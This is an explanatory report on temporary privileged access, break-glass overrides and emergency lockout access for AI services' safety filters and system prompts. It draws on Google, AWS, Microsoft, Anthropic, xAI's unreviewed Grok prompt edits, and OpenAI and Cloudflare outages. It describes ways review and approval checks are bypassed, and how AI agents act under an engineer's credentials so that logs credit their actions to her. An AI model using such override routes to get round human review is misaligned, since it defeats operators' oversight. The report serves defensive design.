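Most companies buy these controls instead of building them. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* covers temporary roles in Azure, its cloud service. *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, discusses temporary access to whole accounts. In April 2025, AWS launched a newer service that controls remote connections to individual servers, or "nodes" (AWS, 2025). *Just-in-time node access using Systems Manager* (AWS, 2026) explains this service in a draft edition for the company's European cloud.

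| | Microsoft, for Azure roles | AWS, for servers |
|---|---|---|
| What the user obtains | A role over a set of cloud resources | Remote connection to a server |
| Approval | Optional; a company that turns it on must name at least one approver | Automatic or manual, depending on the company's policy |
| Reason | A written reason and a ticket number, both optional | The tool asks for a reason when the user tries to connect |
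| Time limit | The company sets a maximum of between 1 and 24 hours | The company sets an access window in its approval policy |
| When time runs out | The user must activate the role again | An open session can continue unless the company has also limited session length |
| Records | Audit history that the company can download | Access requests for one year; optional recordings of Windows remote-desktop sessions |

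Both tools leave the most important decision, whether a second person must approve each request, to the customer. Either can grant access as soon as an engineer asks, which shortens the exposure but gives up two-person control. AWS lets an organisation rule out automatic approval for particular servers across all its accounts, and recommends manual approval for databases and other critical systems. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers, which makes it more likely that one will answer at night.

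Some gaps are easy to miss. Microsoft's ticket field accepts a number without checking it against any ticketing system, so it is not the kind of structured justification that Barrett and colleagues recommend. A company can require an engineer to activate a role from an approved device, but the engineer can then use the role from another device unless a separate policy forbids it. Administrators can also extend a colleague's role assignment without approval, although Microsoft notifies the other administrators.

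The AWS session rule matters most in a long incident. If a company sets a two-hour window but no limit on session length, an engineer who connects in the first minute may still be on the server hours after the window closes. Combining tools makes time limits harder to predict. In June 2025 AWS corrected its guide to using Microsoft's identity service with Amazon's, which had misstated how long a user's access could last.

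The main question for AI configuration is how much each grant lets an engineer change. AWS's *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts* cites changing a production environment's configuration as an example of work that needs special treatment. But a remote connection to a server may let the engineer change much more than one threshold, and the company decides how much a cloud role permits. These tools can limit who gets access and for how long. To limit the edit itself, for instance by refusing any threshold above 0.9, the company needs a safe proxy or a similar check in its own deployment system.

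### Acting alone in an emergency

Some other companies are less strict than Google, which lets nobody enter a foundational service alone, even during an emergency. The Emarsys team requires a colleague's approval for daytime grants but not for on-call grants. AWS suggests a similar policy to its customers, with automatic approval for engineers in the on-call group so that they can get in quickly during an incident.

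The case for a second approver rests on approval being quick when someone is ready to give it. Beekley and Bird say that getting a peer to approve an emergency command "takes a minute". With the invented figures used earlier, a delay that short does far less harm than the risk of skipping review. An intruder or malicious employee also has an obvious reason to claim there is an emergency. For an identity system on which every product depends, a bad change could do so much harm that even a long wait could be worthwhile.

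Arranging that minute takes a lot of staff, though. Czapiński and Wolafka's figure of 14 engineers per rotation covers two sites, with two people on call at once. A start-up with five engineers cannot do this, and its on-call engineer may spend half an hour phoning sleeping colleagues. A colleague who does wake up may know nothing about the fault and approve whatever the engineer proposes, so the company gets a delay and almost no review. Solo access with a time limit, a full log and a check the next morning is a reasonable choice for a small team, particularly if the engineer can only make changes that are easy to reverse.

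Emarsys limits on-call grants to two hours, compared with eight for daytime grants, but gives on-call engineers its widest role. They become owners, who can do anything in the project, because the team can't predict what an emergency will require. The team lists as a risk that an owner can grant or revoke anyone's access without approval. An intruder with the owner role could therefore use the two hours to give himself permanent access. If nobody has to approve a grant, it should at least exclude the power to change permissions and logs.

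Google's engineers also accept solo access as a last resort outside the foundational services. In Czapiński and Wolafka's design, an engineer can request permission to act alone if the approval service is down. The request must include a written reason and should alert security staff. Beekley and Bird allow emergency access only if an incident requires an immediate change, the normal tools are down or can't make that change, and the approval process is unavailable. A colleague being slow to answer would not meet the last condition.

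The disagreement is therefore largely about staffing and the size of the possible harm. A company that keeps two engineers on call gains little from letting one act alone. A company with only one could define two temporary roles for its safety filter. The system would grant the on-call engineer the first role, which can only restore a recent version of the filter, without waiting for approval. The second role, which can loosen a threshold, would still require a colleague's approval.

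### What AI developers disclose

In May 2025 Anthropic reported on the security measures it had introduced under ASL-3, a stricter level of protection for its more capable models. They include two-party control over model weights, the numbers learned in training that someone could use to run a copy of the model. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic reasons that these controls make an intruder who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights.

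This is just-in-time elevation with two-person control, and it closely resembles Google's access on demand. Anthropic does not state how long a permission lasts, how many people may request one, how often they do so or whether the rule changes in an emergency. It lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work, which confirms that some controls had exceptions or bypasses in 2025, but it does not say how many there were or which controls they affected.

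Under the policy then in force, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover the risk from "sophisticated insiders", who included employees who already had access to systems that handle weights or could request temporary access. Two-party control may still deter these employees, but Anthropic did not claim that it would reliably stop one who set out to steal the weights.

The report contains less about production AI configuration. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, along with cryptographic signatures and designated owners for critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Outside partners that run its models must have code review by more than one person and approval controls for access to model deployments. The report does not cover whether an engineer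 needs a second person's approval to edit a system prompt, filter threshold, routing rule or monitoring rule on a live service, or can get that power temporarily.

Google also develops AI, and its production scheme may well cover the services that run its models. But Google Cloud names storage, database and infrastructure systems as the products that use the strictest controls, and does not mention prompts or safety filters.

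Anthropic protects its weights because a thief could run a stolen model without the company's safeguards. But an employee who can change the live configuration could remove some of those safeguards without stealing anything. Some were removed by accident when a flag turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for its contractors. Requiring temporary, two-person access to the weights would not have prevented this, but requiring it for the flag might have.

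## Overriding the review of a change

An engineer with the right role may still need an emergency override, because a careful company also blocks any change that a second person hasn't approved. Google has described one such check, Binary Authorization for Borg, and its override in detail.

### The check at deployment

Google Cloud's description dates from May 2024, and the company warns that its systems may have changed since. The check guards against malicious employees and against outsiders who take over an employee's account. Code review alone wouldn't stop either group if they could send an unreviewed program straight to the servers. Google argues that a live system should reject any deployment that lacks proof of the earlier steps.

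At Google, at least one engineer other than the author approves the code. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and attaches a signed certificate listing the program's sources and its cryptographic hash. If anyone alters the program afterwards, it no longer matches the certificate.

Each service has a policy that defines what may run under its identity. By default, Google must be able to trace the program back to readable source code, and the source must come from a specified place in the company's repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it. Configuration supplied at deployment must go through the same review, so an engineer can't change a setting without review when she starts the program. Changing the policy also requires review, so she can't relax it on her own first.

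When she asks Borg to start a job, its central controller compares the job with the policy. If the job complies, the controller issues it credentials to identify itself to other Google services. Otherwise Borg doesn't start the job, even if she has every permission for that service.

Suppose the company with the misfiring filter has built a similar check. The check rejects a threshold of 0.9 because no colleague has approved that value. But it accepts the version of the filter from before the previous evening's update, because a colleague approved that version when it was new. The safest emergency change may therefore not need an override.

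A check like this covers only what arrives with a deployment. If the filter reads its threshold from a database while it runs, an engineer can change the entry without starting a new job or triggering the check. Cloudflare had a gap of this kind when its configuration skipped the gates that its software had to pass. An AI company needs a second check when someone publishes a prompt or threshold.

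Google also lets services without access to sensitive data use a looser policy or switch the check off, and in rare cases a service can opt out of blocking at deployment if it has an adequate justification. A store of system prompts might contain no personal data and so qualify for a looser policy, although one edit there could change the answers every user receives. An AI company should decide which services to cover by their effect on users as well as the data they hold.

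### Using the emergency flag

Restoring the old filter may remove a protection. Suppose the evening update also taught the filter to recognise a new way of disguising requests for dangerous chemistry. The older version would let those requests through again. Google's engineers warn that rolling back an unstable software release can similarly bring back security holes. The engineer might reasonably decide that a threshold of 0.9 is the smaller risk, and if nobody answers her calls, she needs the override.

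Under Google's procedure, a developer adds an emergency flag to the deployment request and must submit a justification. Borg then starts the job without enforcing the policy. The flag also works when the check has failed and would otherwise block a deployment. Google Cloud describes the procedure as a last resort and does not mention an approver. The flag removes the review, but even with it, only the employees responsible for running a service can deploy under its identity.

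A useful justification for the filter change would give the incident number, the fault, the new threshold and the reason she could not wait. A colleague could start checking from "Painkiller questions refused since last night's update; raising threshold from 0.8 to 0.9; neither approver reachable", but not from "Urgent fix".

Google's system logs the job and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. The owning team can best judge whether the change makes technical sense, but at 3 a.m. its only member awake may be the engineer who made the change. The security team is independent of the repair and may recognise an intruder using a stolen account. For a safety filter, the company should also notify whoever set the threshold at 0.8, since they know which messages the filter was meant to stop.

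The notice doesn't prevent a bad change, but it can shorten the time the change stays live if somebody reads it. Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *Google系统架构解密*, the Chinese edition of a book by Google engineers, want every emergency deployment to trigger an alert and a prompt audit, because attackers may abuse the mechanism. They also see a cultural benefit in letting engineers restore a service quickly, since engineers with a workable emergency route have less reason to resent the normal one.

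Google sells a related check to its cloud customers, who have to set up more of it themselves. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that a customer can override the deployment policy by adding a label to the deployment. The system logs every use of the label, even if the deployment would have passed anyway, but customers have to set up their own alerts. On Cloud Run, which runs customers' applications, a user whose deployment is blocked by the policy sees an error and can override the block by entering a reason and clicking a button. If the customer hasn't set up an alert, the logged reason may go unread.

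### What the snapshot must hold

Google's log entry includes a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code. A snapshot matters more for an emergency change than for an ordinary one, because the unreviewed version may exist nowhere else. Google's default policy keeps readable source code for at least 18 months, even if nobody submitted it to the main repository. A hash alone is not enough, because it can confirm that two texts match but can't recover a lost prompt.

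For an AI service, the snapshot has to cover everything that determined how the service behaved.

| What to save | In the 3 a.m. case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, before and after | 0.8, then 0.9 | Defines the range of messages that the change let through |
| Filter version | The previous evening's update | A message that scores 0.7 in one version may score 0.85 in another |
| Full prompt text, as the model received it | Not edited, but saved anyway | The prompt may contain its own instructions to refuse, which still apply when the filter passes a message |
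| Model version and routing rules | The model answering at 3 a.m., and any model that receives blocked messages | The same prompt can produce different answers from different models |
| Scope and times | All users, from the minute the change took effect | Lets a reviewer find the affected conversations |

The prompt needs particular care because software often assembles it from several pieces, such as a main text, a list of tools and instructions for a particular product. A snapshot of the main text alone could leave out the sentence that caused the problem.

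### Returning to the reviewed state

A service is back in its reviewed state when everything running live matches a version that a second person has approved. Neither the end of the emergency nor the expiry of the engineer's temporary role restores that state.

At Google, an automatic process checks at least once a day for jobs that don't comply with their current policy, including those that engineers deployed with the emergency flag. It notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with the job themselves. In the commercial version, Google Cloud regularly logs such violations if the customer turns the feature on.

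A daily check is better suited to a safe but unreviewed program than to a weakened filter. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant receives 10,000 messages an hour and 1% of them score between 0.8 and 0.9. If the engineer forgets her change, up to 2,400 messages that the old threshold would have blocked could get through before the first reminder. An hourly check would reduce that to about 100. Comparing the live threshold with the approved one takes almost no computation, so a company has little reason to do it only once a day.

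The owners can return to a reviewed state by approving the emergency change or by replacing it with something already approved. Undoing the change may be the wrong choice. In the 3 a.m. case, the last approved combination was the new filter with a threshold of 0.8, which had blocked the questions about painkillers. The day team could repair the filter and keep 0.8, go back to the older filter, or keep 0.9 after a colleague has examined what it lets through.

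This also complicates automatic expiry. If the tool restores 0.8 at 9 a.m. before anyone has repaired the filter, the false refusals start again. A better design would warn the owners an hour earlier and let them extend the override only with a second person's approval.

Restoring the configuration doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. Some users may already have received answers that the filter should have blocked, which is a matter for the later review. If the service loads its prompt only at the start of each conversation, an open conversation may keep an emergency prompt after the engineers have replaced it.

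### Two edits to Grok's prompt

xAI's two unapproved prompt edits in 2025 had no such procedure around them. In February, users on X found a line in Grok's instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation given by Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. An employee who thought the change would help had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), Babuschkin also called the edit "obviously not in line with our values".

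xAI let users see Grok's prompts at the time, so they could read the offending line itself. The company reversed the edit after they complained, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". Openness did work as a way of finding the edit. But on his own account, one employee had been able to change what Grok told the public without asking anyone, and the people who caught it were outsiders.

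The second edit, which set Grok talking about South Africa on 14 May, affected its answers for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. This time people noticed, and VentureBeat describes screenshots from users, including a New York Times journalist, in which Grok kept returning to the subject whatever they had asked.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said it had investigated and reversed the modification. Whoever "circumvented" its code review may have had direct access to the live prompt or misused an emergency path, or the deployment tool may not have enforced approval. xAI did not publish the wording of the edit.

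The edit may have affected more than one topic. When users later asked Grok how many Jews Hitler had killed, it expressed doubt about the accepted figure of six million. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI blamed this answer on the same unauthorised change. Without the text of the edit, nobody outside xAI can judge whether that explanation is plausible.

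xAI presented neither edit as an emergency. Its account of February describes a well-meant mistake, and its account of May describes a breach of company policy.

After the May edit, xAI promised new checks to prevent unreviewed edits. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed. Only the new checks could stop a bad edit before it went live, and xAI gave no details about them.

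### What xAI has done since

The published prompts proved incomplete within two months. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok bot on X, which unexpectedly added old instructions to the bot's existing ones. Grok began to post antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. To find the cause, xAI's engineers had to remove instructions experimentally and compare the results. They blamed three lines, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

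Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that that line does not appear in xAI's published prompt history. He called the company's manual process for updating the public copy inadequate and suggested that it publish each prompt automatically on deployment. A snapshot of the full prompt as Grok received it would have contained the old lines and might have saved the engineers some of their experiments.

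xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the July update. A reviewer could have approved it in good faith, because the change was to code elsewhere in the system and the reviewer might never have seen the instructions that it brought back. Review of prompt changes therefore has to cover the assembled prompt as well as the file that somebody edited.

Later that month xAI handled another problem more openly. Grok 4, its newest model, was searching for Elon Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. Willison reports that the company changed the prompt to tell the model to rely on its own analysis, and published the edit on GitHub. This was a quick repair to a live service and is the closest of these cases to a declared emergency change. The published edit shows what changed, but not whether a second person approved it.

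As of November 2025, only two of eight AI developers, xAI and Anthropic, published system prompts for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The institute also cites the European Union's code of practice for AI, which asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Such a report records the prompt at one moment and would not reveal later edits.

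xAI's publishing then seems to have lapsed. The company has since changed its name, and Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, calls it SpaceXSI. On SpaceXAI's GitHub page, as it stood in September 2026, the collection of Grok prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025, while several of the company's other projects had changed that same month. It is possible that nobody edited Grok's prompts for almost ten months, but it is more likely that the company stopped publishing its edits.

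xAI's 2025 and 2026 safety policies don't require a second person to approve a prompt change. xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards, alongside filters for chemical and biological weapons, because they instruct the model to refuse dangerous requests. An unreviewed prompt edit can therefore weaken a safeguard directly. xAI (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, adds insider threats to the dangers that security should address and describes role-based access with regular reviews. xAI may have an internal rule requiring a second approver, but it has published no evidence that its later changes were approved this way.

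### Declared and undeclared bypass

An engineer who uses an emergency flag declares that she is skipping review. If the procedure resembles Google's, she leaves a reason and a copy of the change, and two teams receive a notice. Someone who skips review without the flag leaves none of these unless another system happens to record the edit. The company may then learn about the change only from its effects.

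That depends on the effects being visible. Grok answers in public on X, and the May edit made it bring up a notorious subject in unrelated conversations. An edit that made a private assistant slightly more willing to discuss dangerous biology might attract no complaints. The undeclared edits that become public are probably the conspicuous ones, so the Grok cases can't show how common undeclared edits are.

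A declared override may be dishonest. A malicious employee can invent an incident, and an intruder can write a convincing reason under a stolen name. But a false reason gives an investigator something to check, and the notice starts that check much earlier than a user's complaint would.

Companies could also detect undeclared changes with a program that compares the live prompt and thresholds with the approved versions every few minutes. It would alert the security team to any difference, whether or not anyone used the emergency flag. If xAI had run such a comparison on 14 May, it could have received an alert within minutes of the 3:15 a.m. edit. People who can't edit the prompt have to control the comparison, because otherwise whoever changes the live text could change the approved copy to match.

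A ban on all unreviewed changes, like the one xAI promised, might make undeclared ones more likely. An engineer who finds a harmful prompt at night and can't reach a reviewer has to leave it running or find a way around the rule. With a declared override, she can fix the prompt, and her colleagues will know in the morning what she changed.

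## Access when the login and approval systems are down

An emergency flag doesn't help engineers who are locked out. Lockouts often begin when the same fault takes down both the service and the engineers' tools.

### How circular dependencies arise

A series of sensible decisions can leave a company with a circular dependency, in which its repair tools rely on the system they repair. Suppose the company with the chat assistant puts its staff login page behind the gateway that carries customers' traffic, so that one team can secure both. It puts the approval tool behind the login page, and the deployment tool accepts only changes approved in that tool. If a bad setting then breaks the gateway, an engineer may know which setting to reverse but be unable to log in, ask for approval or deploy the repair.

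At most companies, an outage of the approval system alone does less damage. SC Media's *When identity governance fails, operations stop* points out that the software for requesting and granting access usually isn't involved in ordinary logins. If it fails, new requests queue up, but people who already have access can generally keep working. Companies that require approval before urgent work are more exposed. Under just-in-time elevation, for example, engineers have no standing access and can't start the work until the system grants them a role.

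Sessions that are already open may keep working when new logins fail. On 21 July 2026, database restarts briefly blocked new logins to ChatGPT twice, but OpenAI reports that users who had already signed in could continue. During Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, the company's test for telling humans from bots failed, and its customer login page depended on that test. According to Cloudflare, customers with neither an open session nor a previously issued access token couldn't log in to change their settings. Some presumably wanted to do so to route their traffic away from Cloudflare.

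Waiving approval whenever the approval system fails would keep access available, but it would also give attackers a reason to overload the system. Cloudflare now uses this kind of rule for its bot detector, which lets traffic through if it can't read a new file and has no old one to use. That makes sense for a website, where a few extra bots do less harm than an outage.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

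OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes the company's worst documented lockout, which began when a new service for collecting measurements from the control servers in its clusters overwhelmed them. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of these clusters, which are groups of machines managed by software called Kubernetes. In each cluster, a few control servers (the "control plane") administer the machines that answer users.

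The new service's configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control servers, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. A test the day before had shown nothing wrong because it used a small cluster. If the work per request grew in proportion to the number of machines, the total load would have grown with the square of that number, so a cluster 50 times the size of the test cluster would have had 2,500 times the load. Engineers had checked how much memory and processing power the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control servers.

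OpenAI's services find one another through DNS, a directory that translates names into network addresses, and DNS also depended on the control servers. Each machine kept copies of recent addresses, so services went on working for a while, which hid the fault as the rollout spread. Over about 20 minutes the copies expired, and services could no longer find each other. Their repeated lookups then added to the load on the control servers.

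| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 p.m. | Engineers merge the change, and automatic deployment starts |
| 2:51–3:20 p.m. | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Customers see the first minor effects, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers start moving traffic away from affected clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | The effect on customers peaks |
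| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | All clusters have recovered |

The engineers found the cause three minutes after the first alert. Removing the new service would have fixed the problem, but the command had to go through the control servers, which were too busy to respond. The first cluster took another 80 minutes to recover, and the whole outage lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes.

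Engineers tried three workarounds at once. They shrank the clusters so that fewer machines sent requests. They blocked network access to the control servers' administrative interface, which stopped new requests and gave the servers time to recover. They also added capacity to the control servers so they could work through the backlog and accept the command. Together these measures restored enough control to remove the service, although OpenAI does not say how much each contributed. Some clusters then stayed slow because many services were downloading what they needed to restart at the same time.

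OpenAI mentions no login or approval rule that kept the engineers out. They probably had all the permissions they needed, so a spare administrator password would not have helped. They needed capacity on the control servers that ordinary requests could not use up, or another way to stop the new service. OpenAI admitted that it had no mechanism for reaching the control servers under such load and promised break-glass mechanisms that would work "in any circumstances". It also promised to make its services less dependent on the control servers, which would reduce the effect of a lockout on users and give engineers more time to end it.

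### What OpenAI has reported since

About six months later, OpenAI again lacked emergency tools. Late on 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update on its rented GPU servers, which run its models, restarted their networking software. This deleted the servers' network routes and disconnected them. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed. Engineers wiped and reinstalled the affected servers, and full recovery took until 3 p.m. the next day, more than 15 hours after the outage began. OpenAI wrote that the "absence of break-glass tooling" for restoring the servers' connections had lengthened the recovery.

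OpenAI's December promise concerned access to the control servers. The tool missing in June would have repaired the network connection of individual machines, so its absence doesn't prove that OpenAI broke that promise. But OpenAI had just been through one lockout and had not yet prepared for another kind. In June, it said it was planning regular recovery drills.

OpenAI's later reports give little evidence of what emergency access it has built. On 28 August 2025, about 69% of attempts to log in or sign up failed. According to OpenAI (2025), engineers moved traffic to other systems and extended the life of users' access tokens so that fewer people had to renew them. The report doesn't mention emergency access for staff, and neither do eleven reports on outages between February and July 2026.

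Engineers could evidently reach the controls in several of those cases. OpenAI reports that on 2 June 2026 they switched off a faulty configuration while some ChatGPT users could not log in. It also reports that on 19 July, after a database behind an internal identity service failed, engineers began redirecting traffic by hand 38 minutes into the incident. Staff may have a separate login, or an emergency path may have worked so smoothly that nobody thought to mention it. None of the eleven reports describes engineers shut out by overloaded control servers, so these outages did not clearly test the mechanism promised in 2024. OpenAI had further disruptions on 30 November and 1 December 2026, and had not explained the second when International Business Times published *Is ChatGPT Down?*

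Some lockouts can end only with another company's help. On 26 December 2024, a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre disabled databases that OpenAI relied on. OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024) explains that OpenAI kept copies in other regions but needed the provider's staff to switch over to them by hand. An emergency account at OpenAI could not have made that switch. ChatGPT took 7 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. After the login failures of July 2026, OpenAI promised direct escalation paths with its infrastructure provider, which should at least make it quicker to find someone who can act.

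### Cloudflare's rebuilt emergency access

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with the security products it sells. A failure across its network can therefore prevent its engineers from reaching the tools they need to repair it, as happened in both of its late-2025 outages. Cloudflare had break-glass procedures at the time, but it says that only "a handful of people" could use them and that they gave access to few tools.

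The company began by listing the tools that engineers need to see what its systems are doing, find faults and change live settings. It then built backup authorisation for 18 key services, so that engineers can still get permission to use them when the normal security system is down. New emergency scripts and proxies support this backup access. A prepared script also leaves an engineer less to remember or type under pressure.

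Cloudflare first tested the routes in small teams, then in a drill on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 people from across its engineering department. Automation keeps the routes working between drills. The company also set up a team to tell customers what was happening, because engineers' findings had not always reached customers in a usable form.

Cloudflare has not published figures for how long engineers took to get in during the drill, how many failed, or how much of the delay in 2025 came from the lockout. It also doesn't say how many people can now use the emergency routes, and the 200 participants did not necessarily all have access. The drill is good evidence that Cloudflare takes the problem seriously, but it gives little basis for estimating how much faster the company's next repair will be.

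### Emergency accounts and offline keys

An emergency account is a highly privileged login that a company keeps for times when its administrators can't sign in. TechTarget's *How to use a Microsoft Entra ID emergency access account* (January 2024) lists situations that call for one in Entra ID, which many companies use to manage logins. An administrator may have entered too many wrong passwords, lost the phone that confirms her identity, or made a mistake in the rules for who may log in. The service that sends confirmation codes may also have failed.

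TechTarget suggests leaving the emergency account without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. That advice is out of date because Microsoft has since begun to require a second factor at its main administration sites, even from emergency accounts. A physical security key kept in a safe is a good choice because it doesn't depend on anyone's phone or a message arriving.

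A Microsoft Entra emergency account still logs in through Entra, so it helps if a company has misconfigured its own login rules but not if Microsoft's login service is down. Engineers need a credential that the server can check by itself during such an outage.

Most Google staff can't open a shell, a session in which they can type any command, on the company's production machines. The few teams that still can must get a colleague's approval, even in an emergency. Google Cloud lets a person open a shell without this approval only to get Google out of a lockout. The keys for this come from a separate, auditable process, and Google stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware.

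An intruder who takes over an engineer's laptop can't copy a key that isn't connected to anything, and the hardware makes the key hard to copy even for someone holding it. But fetching the key takes time, and at the hypothetical $5,000 a minute used earlier, a 20-minute drive to the safe would cost $100,000. Google doesn't disclose how many keys it has, where it keeps them or how often anyone has used one.

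Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to servers, recommends certificates instead. Its *Configuring break-glass SSH Access for Disaster Recovery* explains how to set up a program that regularly obtains a new, short-lived certificate while Teleport is working. If Teleport fails, an engineer can present the latest certificate directly to a server, which can verify the signature without contacting Teleport. A stolen certificate soon expires, but the program can't fetch new ones during an outage, so each certificate has to last longer than the longest outage it is meant to cover. Until then, anyone who can read the certificate files can log in to every server set up this way, so the machine that stores them needs strong protection.

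### A separate network path

A valid key is useless if the engineer can't connect to the server. Out-of-band management gives engineers a second connection that doesn't depend on the main network. Rampour, in *Why network resilience now depends on control*, describes a physically separate network that leads to each machine's console, where an engineer can type commands even if the machine's ordinary connection has failed. This could have helped OpenAI in June 2025, when its servers lost their network routes, but OpenAI was renting the servers and would probably have needed its cloud provider to supply the console.

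Rampour works for Opengear, which sells such equipment and paid for one of the few available sources of numbers, a survey of 514 chief information officers and chief information security officers. Help Net Security's *Most CIOs and CISOs expect to contain attacks* (2026) reports that 93% of the better-prepared group were confident they could isolate compromised systems during an attack while keeping access to everything else. Only 15% of that group said they could get secure management access right away if the main network failed. All the figures are self-reported, and a low figure for management access helps Opengear sell its equipment. Still, respondents had little reason to understate their own readiness, so the 15% is more believable than the 93%.

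The second path also must not have hidden dependencies on the first. If engineers reach the separate network through the company's usual login page, they will lose both paths when that page fails. Emergency information must also be available outside the affected systems. After an outage of Microsoft's email service in November 2026, a businessman quoted in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft Outlook outage* (2026) worried about finding that "the emergency contact list is inside the system we cannot open" and that nobody knew who could authorise a different way of working. A printed list of names, phone numbers and what each person can authorise would solve both problems at almost no cost.

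Rehearsal is the best way to find hidden dependencies on the normal login and approval systems, provided engineers practise with those systems switched off. About one in six organisations in Opengear's survey don't formally test whether their networks can withstand a failure. If the emergency path is untested, a certificate may have expired or a credential holder may have left the company, and engineers will find out only during the outage.

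### How many people should hold access

Cloudflare widened its emergency access because a handful of holders was too few. But each added holder is another person who could misuse their credentials or have them stolen. In an example with invented figures, each of n holders has a 40% chance of answering a call within ten minutes at night and a 0.5% chance each year of having their credential stolen. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody answers within ten minutes is 0.6ⁿ, and the probability that at least one credential is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

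| Number of holders | Chance that nobody answers | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 8% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 20 | less than 0.01% | 10% |
| 200 | practically zero | 63% |

Increasing the number of emergency-access holders from five to ten makes a failed call much rarer for a modest increase in risk, while increasing it from 20 to 200 adds a great deal of risk and almost no availability. Assuming that each holder's availability is independent overstates the availability of large groups, because a fault in the paging system would make all 200 holders unreachable at once. Even a large group therefore needs a second way to be called.

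The best argument for Cloudflare's decision is that the calculation leaves out expertise. A person who answers the phone may know nothing about the broken service. If each of 18 services needs its own ten experts, the company needs 180 credential holders. It can limit the danger by giving each holder access to only one service, so that a stolen credential doesn't expose all 18. Cloudflare's separate backup routes would allow this, but the company doesn't say whether it restricts access this way.

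With Google's solution, as long as the keys stay in a few safes, the risk depends more on the number of keys and the control of the rooms than on how many people may fetch a key. This suits a company with staff near its safes around the clock. A small AI company whose engineers work from home might prefer to give three or four people a hardware key each and accept a higher chance that nobody answers in an emergency.

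An emergency credential for AI configuration should also allow less than a general administrator's login. An engineer with a shell on the server that holds the system prompts can change them, but she may also be able to copy other credentials. Google Cloud warns that an intruder can use a shell to secure lasting access. If the company expects to need only a few kinds of repair, it can prepare a script for each and keep the shell for faults the scripts don't cover.

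### Which safeguards survive

A safeguard can survive a lockout if it doesn't need the failed system in order to work.

| Safeguard | During a lockout |
|---|---|
| Login under the engineer's own name | Lost if the login system is down; possession of a key, and a record of who fetched it, take its place |
| Approval enforced by the approval tool | Lost if the tool is down; the company can require two people to open the safe |
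| Automatic expiry | Survives if the server checks the date on a certificate; lost if a failed system has to remove the privilege |
| Limits on commands | Survive in emergency scripts and proxies that don't depend on the failed system; a full shell has none |
| Session recording | Survives if the emergency path has its own recorder |
| Alerts to the security team | Survive if they travel by a separate channel |
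| After-the-fact review | Survives, but depends on the record |

Session recording is easy to lose by accident during emergency access. Teleport warns that its emergency route bypasses the product's session recording and audit log, and advises customers to investigate every use immediately. Without a recording, the investigator may have to rely on the server's own logs and the engineer's memory. Google keeps complete transcripts of shell sessions even in a lockout. Someone with full control of a machine can usually delete files on it, so the recorder should send each line to separate storage as the engineer types.

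A colleague can also check each command by phone before the engineer runs it, which requires no approval software. This catches honest mistakes but won't stop a dishonest engineer, because nothing forces her to make the call. A safe with two locks would stop her, but it brings back the risk that the second person can't be reached, which is presumably why Google allows solo access here.

Restoring an already approved version needs no new review, so the firm with the misfiring filter could store the last few approved versions on the filter's own servers, along with a script that switches between them and accepts an offline key. If the login and approval systems failed at 3 a.m., the on-call engineer could then restore the pre-update version by herself.

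## Emergency access in the hands of AI agents

The engineer who restores the old filter at 3 a.m. may have an AI agent do the work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of steps and runs commands to carry them out. It can search logs much faster than a tired person, but it can also change a live system before anyone has read its plan. How much damage it can do depends on its privileges.

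### Whose privileges the agent uses

The agent often works under the engineer's role. She logs in, activates the role and starts the agent, which sends its commands with her credentials. The colleague who approved her temporary grant considered her and her stated reason but did not see the agent's plan, which may not have existed yet. The grant still expires on time, but companies choose time limits to suit human working speed, and an agent can run a great many commands in two hours.

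The log then records the agent's actions as the engineer's. Access rules may not be able to distinguish the two either. According to the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud, a rule that checks who is making a request receives the name of the role, not the name of the user who assumed it.

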